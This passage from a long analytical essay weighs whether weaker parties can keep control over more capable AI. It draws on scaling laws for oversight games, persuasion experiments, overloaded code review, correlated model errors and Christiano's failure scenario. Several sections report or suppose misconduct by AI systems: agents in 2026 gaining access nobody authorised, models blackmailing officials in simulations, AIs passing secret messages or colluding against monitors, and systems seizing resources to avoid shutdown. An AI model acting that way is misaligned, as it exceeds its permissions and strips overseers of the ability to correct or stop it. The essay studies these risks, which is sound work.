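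These experiments show that debate can help, but not how much it helps as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Max Tegmark (who argued against LeCun in the Munk Debate) and colleagues, tried to measure that. It treated supervision as a game between a weaker model and a stronger one, gave language models Elo ratings for general ability, and studied how those ratings translated into success at four such games. The games were debate; Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify the liars among them; a game in which the supervisor looks for a security hole planted in computer code; and a war game in which the supervisor tries to contain an AI system that is trying to escape.

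They also considered a ladder of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. With the best number of rungs, they estimated these chances of success when the strongest model was 400 points ahead of the first supervisor:

| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hole in code | 10.0% |
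| War game | 9.4% |

In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect about 9 percent of the points. Supervisors in the last two games did hardly better than that, so their role gave them little advantage over an ordinary weaker player. Supervisors did much better in debate but still failed almost half the time. Their chances fell further when they supervised even stronger systems.

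Engels and colleagues tested 2025 models in small games, and a real supervisor would have tools that the supervisors in those games lacked, such as the power to cut off the other side's computer. Their result also depends on a wide gap in ability. People who only ever supervised systems slightly more able than themselves would do much better, and a developer could in principle aim for that by moving slowly. But the experiments don't support the idea that a weaker supervisor can keep up with any system if the rules are clever enough.

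### AI against expert persuaders

Debaters try to persuade a judge, and in Hinton's scenario an AI tries to persuade the person in charge of the off switch. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, because they think skilled humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the best test so far of AI's persuasive skill. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

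In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, usually for about 15 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The elite debaters chose the topics and had eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuader in each skilled group could win £1,000. The figures below are the average shift in rating compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

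| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human was reliably better than the AI.

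AI lost its advantage only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. The AI seems to have won by giving more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them, and across all the groups, those that made more claims tended to be more persuasive. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants could barely tell whether claims were accurate, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made.

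In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

Hinton can point out that AI has already beaten the best human persuaders researchers could recruit, at a task where he expected it to be dangerous. But shifting someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is very different from persuading an engineer to leave a dangerous machine running, and giving pennies to charity is not against one's interests in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. They had already raised that objection to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus. The results therefore don't refute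 their prediction, but their reason for it looks weaker, because people turned out not to be close to the limit of persuasion by text.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and its effect on donations had disappeared. This fading matters a great deal for elections but less for an off switch, because the AI only has to make the person in charge of the switch hesitate once.

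The experiments also suggest that limiting a supervised system to short messages, sent to its supervisor at a human pace, would remove much of what made it so persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of limit on power, though it would leave the supervisor knowing less about what the system is doing. Debate may offer some protection too, because the opposing system can produce claims just as fast, whereas participants in these conversations heard only one side.

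### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Supervisors can fail because they have too much to read, even when no one persuades them of anything. Software companies are the best place to see this, since programmers traditionally check each other's work. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records for 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached this target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90 percent of them. The paper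 attributes only part of this increase to AI. Its main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same months, is that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect is uncertain.

The added work went to the reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The number of pull requests with no human review therefore grew about ninefold.

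Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Half of all pull requests continued to get a silent approval, meaning a person approved them without writing anything. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, but the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, so careful attention per person stayed about the same regardless of the AI's output.

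Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this when they said that a person who has to approve everything becomes a rubber stamp. The results may also give their view some support, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss some defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The company they studied was also unusually keen on AI and put no limits on its use, so both the gains and the strain may be smaller elsewhere.

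Volunteers who maintain free software have had similar trouble. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little previous involvement in a project got theirs through faster than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work by humans alone. Reviewing AI's work properly also seems to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-written code than with human code.

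These reviewers were checking ordinary code, not the work of a system trying to deceive them, and they let more of it through unread because it was usually fine. A supervisor who has come to expect good work is badly placed to catch the rare exception. Organisations that depend on AI may also lose the staff who could have checked it, which is one reason Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, expect a government that delegates work to AI to find it hard to take the work back.

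### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories went beyond what their developers had authorised, and the developers then paused or restricted some of their systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI published two technical reports on the best-known incident and that Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training.

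Commentators drew opposite conclusions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for several days, and rejected the idea that the affair was a marketing stunt. An article from the University of Sydney blamed a gross security failure at OpenAI. It said that the models were only trying to solve the test they had been given, and that people who say they went rogue are blaming the technology for the company's mistake.

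The two readings are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that the developers gave their systems more opportunity than they meant to, which is a failure to limit power, and then responded as the makers of any faulty product should. The developers still owned the computers, and when they decided to stop a system, it stopped. Hinton's supporters can answer that the people who knew these systems best tried to limit their power and failed. The systems used skill to get access that nobody had given them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be able to block that step from capability to power.

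The pauses are weaker evidence about superhuman AI than about the systems of 2026. As far as anyone has reported, those systems were pursuing their immediate tasks and made no serious attempt to prevent their developers from pausing them. Stockfish makes no such attempt either. A system that understood what it would lose from a pause might have used the same skill, in the days before anyone noticed, to make sure a pause would come too late.

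## What keeps the weaker party in charge, compared across the cases

A developer can switch off a chess program because the program has no way to resist being switched off. Generals could resist an order to step down, and they comply for quite different reasons. The table lists the reasons in each case alongside a rough estimate of the capability gap.

| Weaker and stronger party | Capability gap | Control or steering | What holds the stronger party in place | Who enforces it | What failure looks like |
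|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders and expert staff | Small, and reversed once the powers of office count | Control, with many lost decisions | Law, careers, loyalty to the office | Courts, police, other officials | Quiet obstruction; very rarely a Stalin |
| Shareholders and executives | Small, mostly a gap in information | Control through a board | Pay, fear of dismissal or takeover | Directors, judges, rival buyers | Waste and fraud |
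| Child monarchs and regents | Large for some years | Often neither | Succession rules, rival nobles, the king's coming of age | Other nobles | A figurehead, or a deposed or murdered king |
| Civilian governments and armies | Small in ability, but the army has more force | Control | Professional norms, pay, divided command | Other officers, ordinary soldiers | A coup |
| Infants and parents | Large | Steering | An inherited motive to care | Relatives, neighbours, courts | Neglect or abandonment |
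| Parasites and hosts | Large | Steering | Effects on the body that evolved to fit the host | Nobody | The host learns how the parasite works, as with the Guinea worm |
| Cats and owners | Large | Steering | Affection, and a purr that sounds a little like a baby | Hardly anybody | An animal shelter |
| People and chess programs | Program far ahead at chess, behind in everything else | Control | The program considers only chess moves | Nobody needs to | None so far |
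| People and the AI agents of 2026 | Mixed | Control, with lapses | Limits on access; developers own the computers | Developers | Break-ins that go unnoticed for days |

In these cases, the weaker party has real control only when the capability gap is small, mixed or limited to one skill. It can at best steer the stronger party when the gap is large and general. Hinton's narrow claim predicts this pattern.

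The human cases can't show how much of the protection comes from the small gap in ability, because weaker humans usually have allies as well. Child monarchs come closest to separating the two factors, since a nine-year-old king can't judge his regent's decisions however many allies he has. Strong and loyal allies could keep a child's title safe until he grew up to rule, as Henry III's did in England, but adults governed for him until then because his allies could not give him control while the gap lasted.

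### Why clever people do not run the world

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the book's website, answers the common objection that the cleverest people are not in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars often do better than nerds. But they use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice. Charisma and a soldier's aim come from the brain, just as book learning does. A president and an economist are nearly equal in intelligence in this sense, so which of them gives the orders hardly matters to the argument about AI.

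This fits the upper half of the table well. The average Swedish economist scored only about a third of a standard deviation higher than the average member of parliament on the army's test. A reader of The Argument, a magazine, made the same point in a comment about IQ scores, writing that someone with 130 may not plan better than someone with 120 but almost certainly plans better than someone with 80.

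A calculation with invented figures illustrates how holding office can protect a weaker party against a slightly abler rival but not a far abler one. Suppose the party with the higher total of ability, position and luck wins control, and the difference in luck between the two parties follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the economist is 0.33 ahead in ability and neither holds office, the economist wins 63 percent of the time. If the politician holds an office worth 2, that falls to about 5 percent. A challenger who is 3 ahead in ability beats the same office-holder 84 percent of the time, and one who is 6 ahead almost always wins.

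The result depends on each extra unit of ability helping as much as the last. If ability stops helping at some point, because there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be or how well anyone can predict events, an office worth 2 might be enough to hold off any challenger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they lie far above the human level.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, objects in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains. By that definition, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an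 empire. So Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

His objection also applies to the word "capability". If it covers money, force and legal position, then whoever wins will nearly always turn out to have been more capable, and we learn very little from Hinton's rule. The useful question is whether a party with superior ability can use it to get money, force and legal position. Among humans it often can't, as Trevithick found. Humans did turn their advantage over other animals into power, but slowly. People have had roughly their present brains for 200,000 years or more, and for most of that time they were not particularly common. They also needed accumulated knowledge, tools and large numbers. The comparison with mice therefore involves much more than a difference in brains.

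Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably reply that an AI system starts out with most of that knowledge and can be copied. A reader of Patel's essay imagined thousands of copies that combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people and work towards the same ends. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, goes further in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks there would be a problem even if AI systems had roughly human abilities. On that view, something other than the small gap in ability among humans must have kept the weaker party safe.

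### A title on its own

A weaker party can hold a position of authority and still lose control when the things that normally support that position fail. So the positions that many critics of Hinton point to, such as the presidency or ownership of shares, aren't enough on their own to keep the weaker party in charge. Edward V had a better claim to the English throne than his uncle, but his uncle took it. Henry IV of Germany was still king when the archbishop's men carried him up the Rhine, and Enron's shareholders still owned the company while its executives ruined it.

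The human cases show that a weaker party can stay in charge when it has courts, rivals, shared loyalties or something the other side needs. They provide little evidence about a party that has none of these, which is the strongest argument against drawing comfort from them. People would presumably start out owning the computers that run superhuman AI and having the legal right to give it orders. Whether they would also have the other supports has to be considered separately for each one.

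### Shared values and upbringing

Officials and the politicians they serve mostly grew up in the same country, went to similar schools and would be ashamed of the same things. De Gaulle's conscripts refused to join the generals' revolt partly because they thought of themselves as Frenchmen first and the generals' men second. Shared values require the least effort of all the supports, because nobody has to enforce a value that the other party already holds.

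AI systems have something like an upbringing. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies then train them to be helpful and honest. The trained systems usually behave as a decent person would, but the models that sometimes blackmailed officials in Anthropic's simulations had the same kind of upbringing. A system trained on human writing will know what people value, much as a historian knows what the Romans valued, but it may not share those values.

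People's shared weaknesses also help keep the weaker party in charge. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture outline, points out that laws suit people because people can't process much information, tend towards favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. A minister who respects the courts may need them when he is old or out of office, but a superhuman AI would have less to fear without them. It might still follow the rules if it cared about people, but its obedience would then depend on that care rather than on shared weaknesses.

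### Mutual dependence

Governments look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states serve human needs largely as a by-product of this dependence, and that public education and wide political participation are responses to it. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. States that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to act more independently of them.

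*Liberty by Design*, an essay on AI and tyranny, applies the same reasoning to automation. Most soldiers would refuse a direct order to fire on civilians, and any company, government or army fails if enough people leave it. A commander with a fully automated army does not have to worry that soldiers will refuse or leave.

Being needed gives people no power if they can't withhold what the other side needs, which is why slaves gained none from being indispensable. People could now withhold a good deal from AI systems, because people make the chips, run the power stations and repair the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, as The Spectator noted in its review of their book. They expect it to end that dependence when it can. According to a Bucknell University course page (2026), they argue that it would prefer automated power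 because people could otherwise shut it off. How long people keep this advantage depends on how soon robots can build and repair factories. Meanwhile, people are also becoming dependent on AI, and withholding would do them more harm with each hospital or electricity grid that relies on it.

Some economists would reply that people will always have something to trade, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 100 inspections in an hour, while a person can produce one design or four inspections. For each inspection, the system gives up one design, while the person gives up a quarter of one. Both gain if the person inspects and the system gives them half a design for each inspection, even though the system is better at both jobs.

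The theory is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will earn enough to live on, or that the system will trade for what it could take. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people would mostly slow a superintelligence down. They note that a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who consult an AI often diagnose worse than the AI does by itself. If they are right, mutual dependence will protect people only until machines can do the remaining work.

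### Rivals and replacements

Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive because someone else wants the job. Changing AI suppliers looks even easier, since a customer can do it in an afternoon, but the replacement would be another AI system, and there may be few to choose from. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, described to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez a future with between one and five AI companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest systems. He said about ten minds would then "get to decide almost everything".

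Rivalry among strong parties can protect a weak one. Siam kept its independence in the 19th century partly because Britain and France both preferred a buffer between their colonies, although it had to give up territory to each. In much of Africa, the rivals came to terms instead. European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming African land, and no African ruler took part. Even in Siam, the king had no control over Britain or France. If rival AI systems left people alone for similar reasons, people might survive, but they would not be in charge.

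### Enforcers as able as the agent

Executives usually obey court orders because judges and police together have more power than any executive. Such enforcement can protect even a dog's money. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her Maltese, Trouble. A judge reduced the sum to $2 million, and the dog's keepers spent money from the trust on it for the rest of its life. They couldn't keep the money for themselves because other humans would have stopped them. The dog was protected, but it had no say in the judge's decision to cut its inheritance.

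The law protected Trouble because people want courts to respect wills in general. AI systems that traded with one another would presumably want laws too, and people might benefit from the same laws. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the systems could leave people out of those laws. Just as nobody refuses to do business with a farmer because he takes eggs from his hens, one AI would have no reason to distrust another for taking things from people. AI systems might also read one another's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a third system that both trust. People could not join such deals because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

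Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. They predict that humans would soon have nearly all the real power, though they don't claim to know how the arrangement would end. The prediction is fair, and many boy kings were in a similar position. But the mice did not choose which humans to let into the city, and they could not have examined those humans beforehand or changed what they wanted.

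### Supplying the missing supports by design

The best reply to the argument so far is that people will build superhuman AI from the beginning, if anyone builds it at all. Presidents, shareholders and babies have to take the stronger party as they find it. The sultans of Egypt trained their soldiers, but started with boys who had ordinary human ambitions and friendships. LeCun told The Hub that people "have agency in building it", and if something that keeps the weaker party in charge in other cases is missing, they can try to add it.

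In the *Fordham Law Review*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose a substitute for the soldier who refuses to fire on civilians. They argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse orders that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. If AI agents could be trained to do this, an automated army would keep a restraint that, according to *Liberty by Design*, it would lose. This restraint would not protect people from a government that changed the law before giving the order.

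Another approach is to have AI systems check one another, so that the enforcers are as capable as the systems they watch. LeCun already relies on this against human criminals, telling The Hub that good people will have the more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded than bad ones. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for nanotechnology, has developed the idea furthest for AI systems that nobody trusts. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in AI Prospects, he says that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish it around 1990.

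Drexler would divide a large task among many AI systems, as an organisation divides work among departments, with no single system handling all of it. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan with the help of competing AI advisers. Specialised systems would then carry it out step by step, while others monitored the work and reported to people.

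Drexler argues that designers can make it harder for AI systems to conspire by choosing the conditions they work under. Conspiracy is easier for a few similar systems that can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do. It is harder for many dissimilar systems with opposed objectives, little contact and no memory of earlier rounds, especially if a report from one system is enough to stop it. A system that keeps nothing after answering a single question cannot return a favour. Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions that hinder conspiracy, since varied critics find more mistakes and fixed systems give steadier results.

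### Whether the checkers would conspire

Yudkowsky and Soares reject such schemes in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, comparing them to a few children governing a city of sociopaths who are busy fighting each other. The children have a chest of treasure and reward anyone who reports a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

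To put their comparison in numbers, suppose a system gets 10 for reporting a plot, 100 for joining one that succeeds, and nothing for joining one that fails. It should report as long as the plot's chance of success is below 10 percent. Drexler's conditions are meant to keep that chance low. People can also raise the reward, but it has to come out of what the plotters would seize, so a plot that is sure to succeed always yields more. As the systems become more capable, Drexler's scheme has to rely more on the conditions and less on the reward.

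Yudkowsky and Soares also think each added system creates another way for things to go wrong. A monitor has to be clever enough to understand the tricks of the system it watches, but not so clever that it needs monitoring too. They report that AI models can already send each other secret messages, even when trained separately.

Bayesian Investor is less sure in the essay *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022). The essay argues that the US constitution works because politicians have only a limited ability to collude, whereas AI systems will have better tools for cooperation and so will probably cooperate more with each other than with people. Bayesian Investor expects something between ideal checks and balances and a single united government of machines, but can't tell which is closer to the truth.

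Drexler is right that conspiracy is not inevitable, and Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the opposite view without proving it. But designers have to choose the conditions Drexler relies on and keep to them. Companies now sell AI agents that often remember earlier steps, work on one task for hours and exchange messages with other agents, because customers find such agents more useful. All three features bring the agents closer to the conditions that Drexler says help conspirators.

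### Whether the checkers would make the same mistakes

Checkers can also fail together without conspiring. If five checkers each miss 30 percent of dangerous plans, and their misses are independent, all five will miss about 0.2 percent of the plans. If each still misses the same 30 percent, but half of those misses are plans that every checker misses, the five together will miss about 15 percent, and a hundred such checkers would still miss 15 percent.

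Existing language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key, where capable people would agree too. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from judging whether a plan is dangerous.

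In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark other models' written answers, which is closer to a checker's work. All nine judging models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of those from a better model of another family. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the other model 51 percent.

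Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model learns more from a weak supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own. Developers could measure how alike two models' mistakes are and choose a checker whose mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. But Goel and colleagues too found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so developers will have less variety to choose from when they need a checker able to follow a very capable system.

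## Failures that can be repaired and failures that cannot

Customers often use experts whose work nobody checks, and they mostly benefit. A taxi passenger controls the ride by naming the destination, but a passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell whether the driver took a short route. Economists call such services *credence goods*. The seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often can't judge the result even afterwards. Other examples are dentistry, car repairs and much of the work that people now give to AI systems.

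### How often experts cheat their customers

Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, review experiments that measured how sellers use this advantage, including some of their own. In Athens, their team took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes. Three experimenters travelled each route at almost the same time. One named the destination in Greek and said nothing else. Another added in Greek that he did not know the city, and the third said the same in English. All three carried GPS recorders, so the team could compare the routes and work out the correct fares.

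*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013) found that taxi drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. Drivers also overcharged 23 percent of foreigners but only 6 percent of Greeks, who presumably knew the national tariff. Overcharging added about €3 to the fare, so foreigners lost an average of about 70 cents a ride to it, and less than €1 to detours. The drivers kept the extra money and would almost certainly never see the passenger again, yet they charged more than three quarters of foreigners correctly.

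Sellers cheat more when someone other than the customer is paying. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, tested this with computer repairs. They disabled one memory module in each of several identical computers, which produced a clear error message, and took the computers to 61 repair shops in Austria. Customers who asked for a bill paid about €70 on average, and customers who said that the bill was for their insurance paid €129. About a third of the difference came from parts and repairs that the computer didn't need. The rest came from shops overstating their working time by about half an hour.

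Incompetence can do as much damage as greed. Henry Schneider (2012) took a car with prearranged defects to garages 91 times. Mechanics recommended completely unnecessary repairs on about 30 percent of the visits and missed at least one of the defects on about 80 percent. When he posed as a local looking for a regular mechanic, they charged him less for the diagnosis but did not diagnose the car any better.

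In the best of these experiments, *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017), a trained patient with a shallow patch of decay between two teeth took the same x-ray to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. Four dentists who helped with the study had independently agreed that the decay needed no filling, only good brushing and a check a year later. Fifty of the 180, or 28 percent, recommended at least one filling. Some recommended six, and the 50 together named 13 different teeth.

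The patient's next x-ray showed that the decay had not spread. The unnecessary work would have cost 535 francs on average. A patient who accepted a random dentist's recommendation would have wasted about 150 francs per visit on average, and a filling can make later decay more likely. Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment recommended fillings more often, which suggests that some did so because they had free time.

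People in Zurich are still right to go to the dentist, because going without one is worse and the law limits what a bad expert can do. Uwe Dulleck and colleagues (2011) set up laboratory markets in which sellers, but not buyers, knew which of two qualities the buyer needed. When the rules obliged sellers to deliver at least what the buyer needed, buyers agreed to 82 percent of possible trades, and the market produced 84 percent of the possible gains. Without the rule, the figures were 45 percent and 18 percent. Sellers could still overcharge under the rule, but they could not leave buyers with something useless. In real markets, such a rule works only if a court can recognise the failure and the seller is still around to pay compensation.

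### The arithmetic of repeated and final failures

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone delegates 1,000 tasks and 2 percent fail. If each success gains 1 and each failure loses 5, the net gain is 980 minus 100, or 880. With losses of that size, delegation would be worthwhile until one task in six failed. At a 2 percent failure rate, it would be worthwhile until each failure lost 49 times what a success gains. Ten times as many tasks would bring ten times the gains and ten times the losses, which is the pattern Hanson expects from AI.

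The sum works because a failed task doesn't affect the other 999. A failure that nobody can recover from also cancels every gain that would have come later. If the chance of such a failure is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is about 90 percent for a century and 37 percent for a thousand years.

At the same failure rate, failures that cannot be repaired can reduce total gains more than failures that can. Suppose a society gains one unit of benefit from AI in every good year, and each year has a 1 percent chance of going wrong. If it loses 5 units in a bad year and starts afresh the next, the average total over a century is 99 − 5 = 94. If the first bad year ends the gains for good, the average total is about 63, even if the failure does no other harm.

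These figures hold only if the risk stays constant, and people may learn to reduce it. If the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years, the chance of getting through the century would be about 82 percent, and it would hardly fall after that. More than half of the danger would come in the first decade, before people had learned much. If the risk rose as AI systems became more capable, the chance would be below 37 percent. Nobody has a good way to measure the yearly risk from AI, so these figures are not forecasts.

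### For whom a failure is final

The same failure can be final for one party and repairable for another. Edward V lost his throne for good in 1483, but England had a new king within weeks. Soldiers have carried out more than 200 successful coups since 1950, and nearly all the countries involved still exist. A bankrupt company may close, but its customers can buy from another. When the European monarchies that kept choosing rulers by election or seniority disappeared, their neighbours survived and could see which rule of succession had worked better.

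In all these cases, somebody outside the failure was left to repair the damage and learn from it. Rudyard Griffiths, who interviewed LeCun and Tegmark for The Hub, counted a setback as existential if human civilisation could not recover from it and return to its earlier course. No outsider would be left to step in after such a setback. The history of coups is therefore much more reassuring for citizens than for rulers, and if AI systems took control from humanity as a whole, people would be in the rulers' position.

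### Agents that fail together

The Zurich dentists made different mistakes, and that protected their patients. The chance that two dentists picked at random would both recommend a filling was less than 8 percent, and even then they might have named different teeth. A second opinion would have exposed most of the bad advice, but not if all 180 practices had relied on copies of one AI system.

The table compares 1,000 independent agents with 1,000 copies of one system that always fail together, using the same invented figures as before.

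| | Independent agents | Copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 2% for each | 2% for all at once |
| Average number of failures | 20 | 20 |
| Usual outcome | 12 to 28 failures | No failures |
| Worst plausible outcome | About 40 failures | 1,000 failures |
| Average net gain, if each failure costs 5 | 880 | 880 |

The averages are equal only if each failure does the same damage however many others happen at the same time. That is unlikely, because 20 failures leave 980 working agents to take over the tasks and find the fault, while 1,000 failures leave none. If a joint failure did ten times as much damage as the same failures one by one, the copies would produce 980 − 1,000 = −20 on average, and they would not be worth using. They would still look better than the independent agents for years, because in most years nothing would go wrong.

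Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they work on different tasks and so rarely fail at the same moment. But a single cause can affect them all. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Technicians were able to repair many of the machines by hand because they knew how the computers worked and the computers did not resist.

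Different companies' models also share many mistakes, and LeCun has described a possible reason. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that at the VivaTech conference he complained that AI companies poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, and called the result a monoculture. He worried that the companies would all miss a better design, but a monoculture also makes them more likely to adopt the same bad design.

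### Christiano's scenario

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how a joint failure could become irreversible. Companies, police forces and armies come to rely on AI systems. Some of these systems seek influence, and they behave well because good behaviour wins them more of it. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company might take the money and run, or a police system might start seizing resources to stop officials from shutting it down. People know the danger exists but not how large it is, and protection is expensive, so they wait for a clear warning.

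Eventually people depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system had reason to cooperate while people could replace it and repair the damage it did, but now it may gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from cooperating. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse. Others then face situations unlike those in their training and fail too, and frightened people make mistakes of their own.

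Christiano distinguishes this from other breakdowns of complicated systems, which it might at first resemble, because people would afterwards face powerful systems that still sought influence and that they probably could not get rid of. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order, find that nothing happens, and discover that their emergency response depends on the same machines.

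The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the essay, was not convinced that the systems would let this happen. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He pointed out that people might never recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make it likely, because the leaders would need some way to coordinate.

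Wei Dai, another commenter, replied by citing China's Warlord Era. After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, many military commanders became independent rulers without much of a common plan, because each could see that the government in Beijing was too weak to punish him. Dai thought that today's leaders mostly refrain from coups because they would gain nothing by them. Ngo answered that much depends on how powerful the AI systems are. A group of them would find it hard to cause a catastrophe against the opposition of the rest if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had about as much as a country.

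China survived the Warlord Era, and by 1928 the Nationalists had reunited most of it, at least in name. But the warlords needed peasants to tax and young men to recruit, and they grew old and died. Another reader of the essay imagined a less complete failure, in which AI systems ruled the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems. Some people would still govern themselves, though the reader expected most such partial failures to be unstable.

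### LeCun's turbojets

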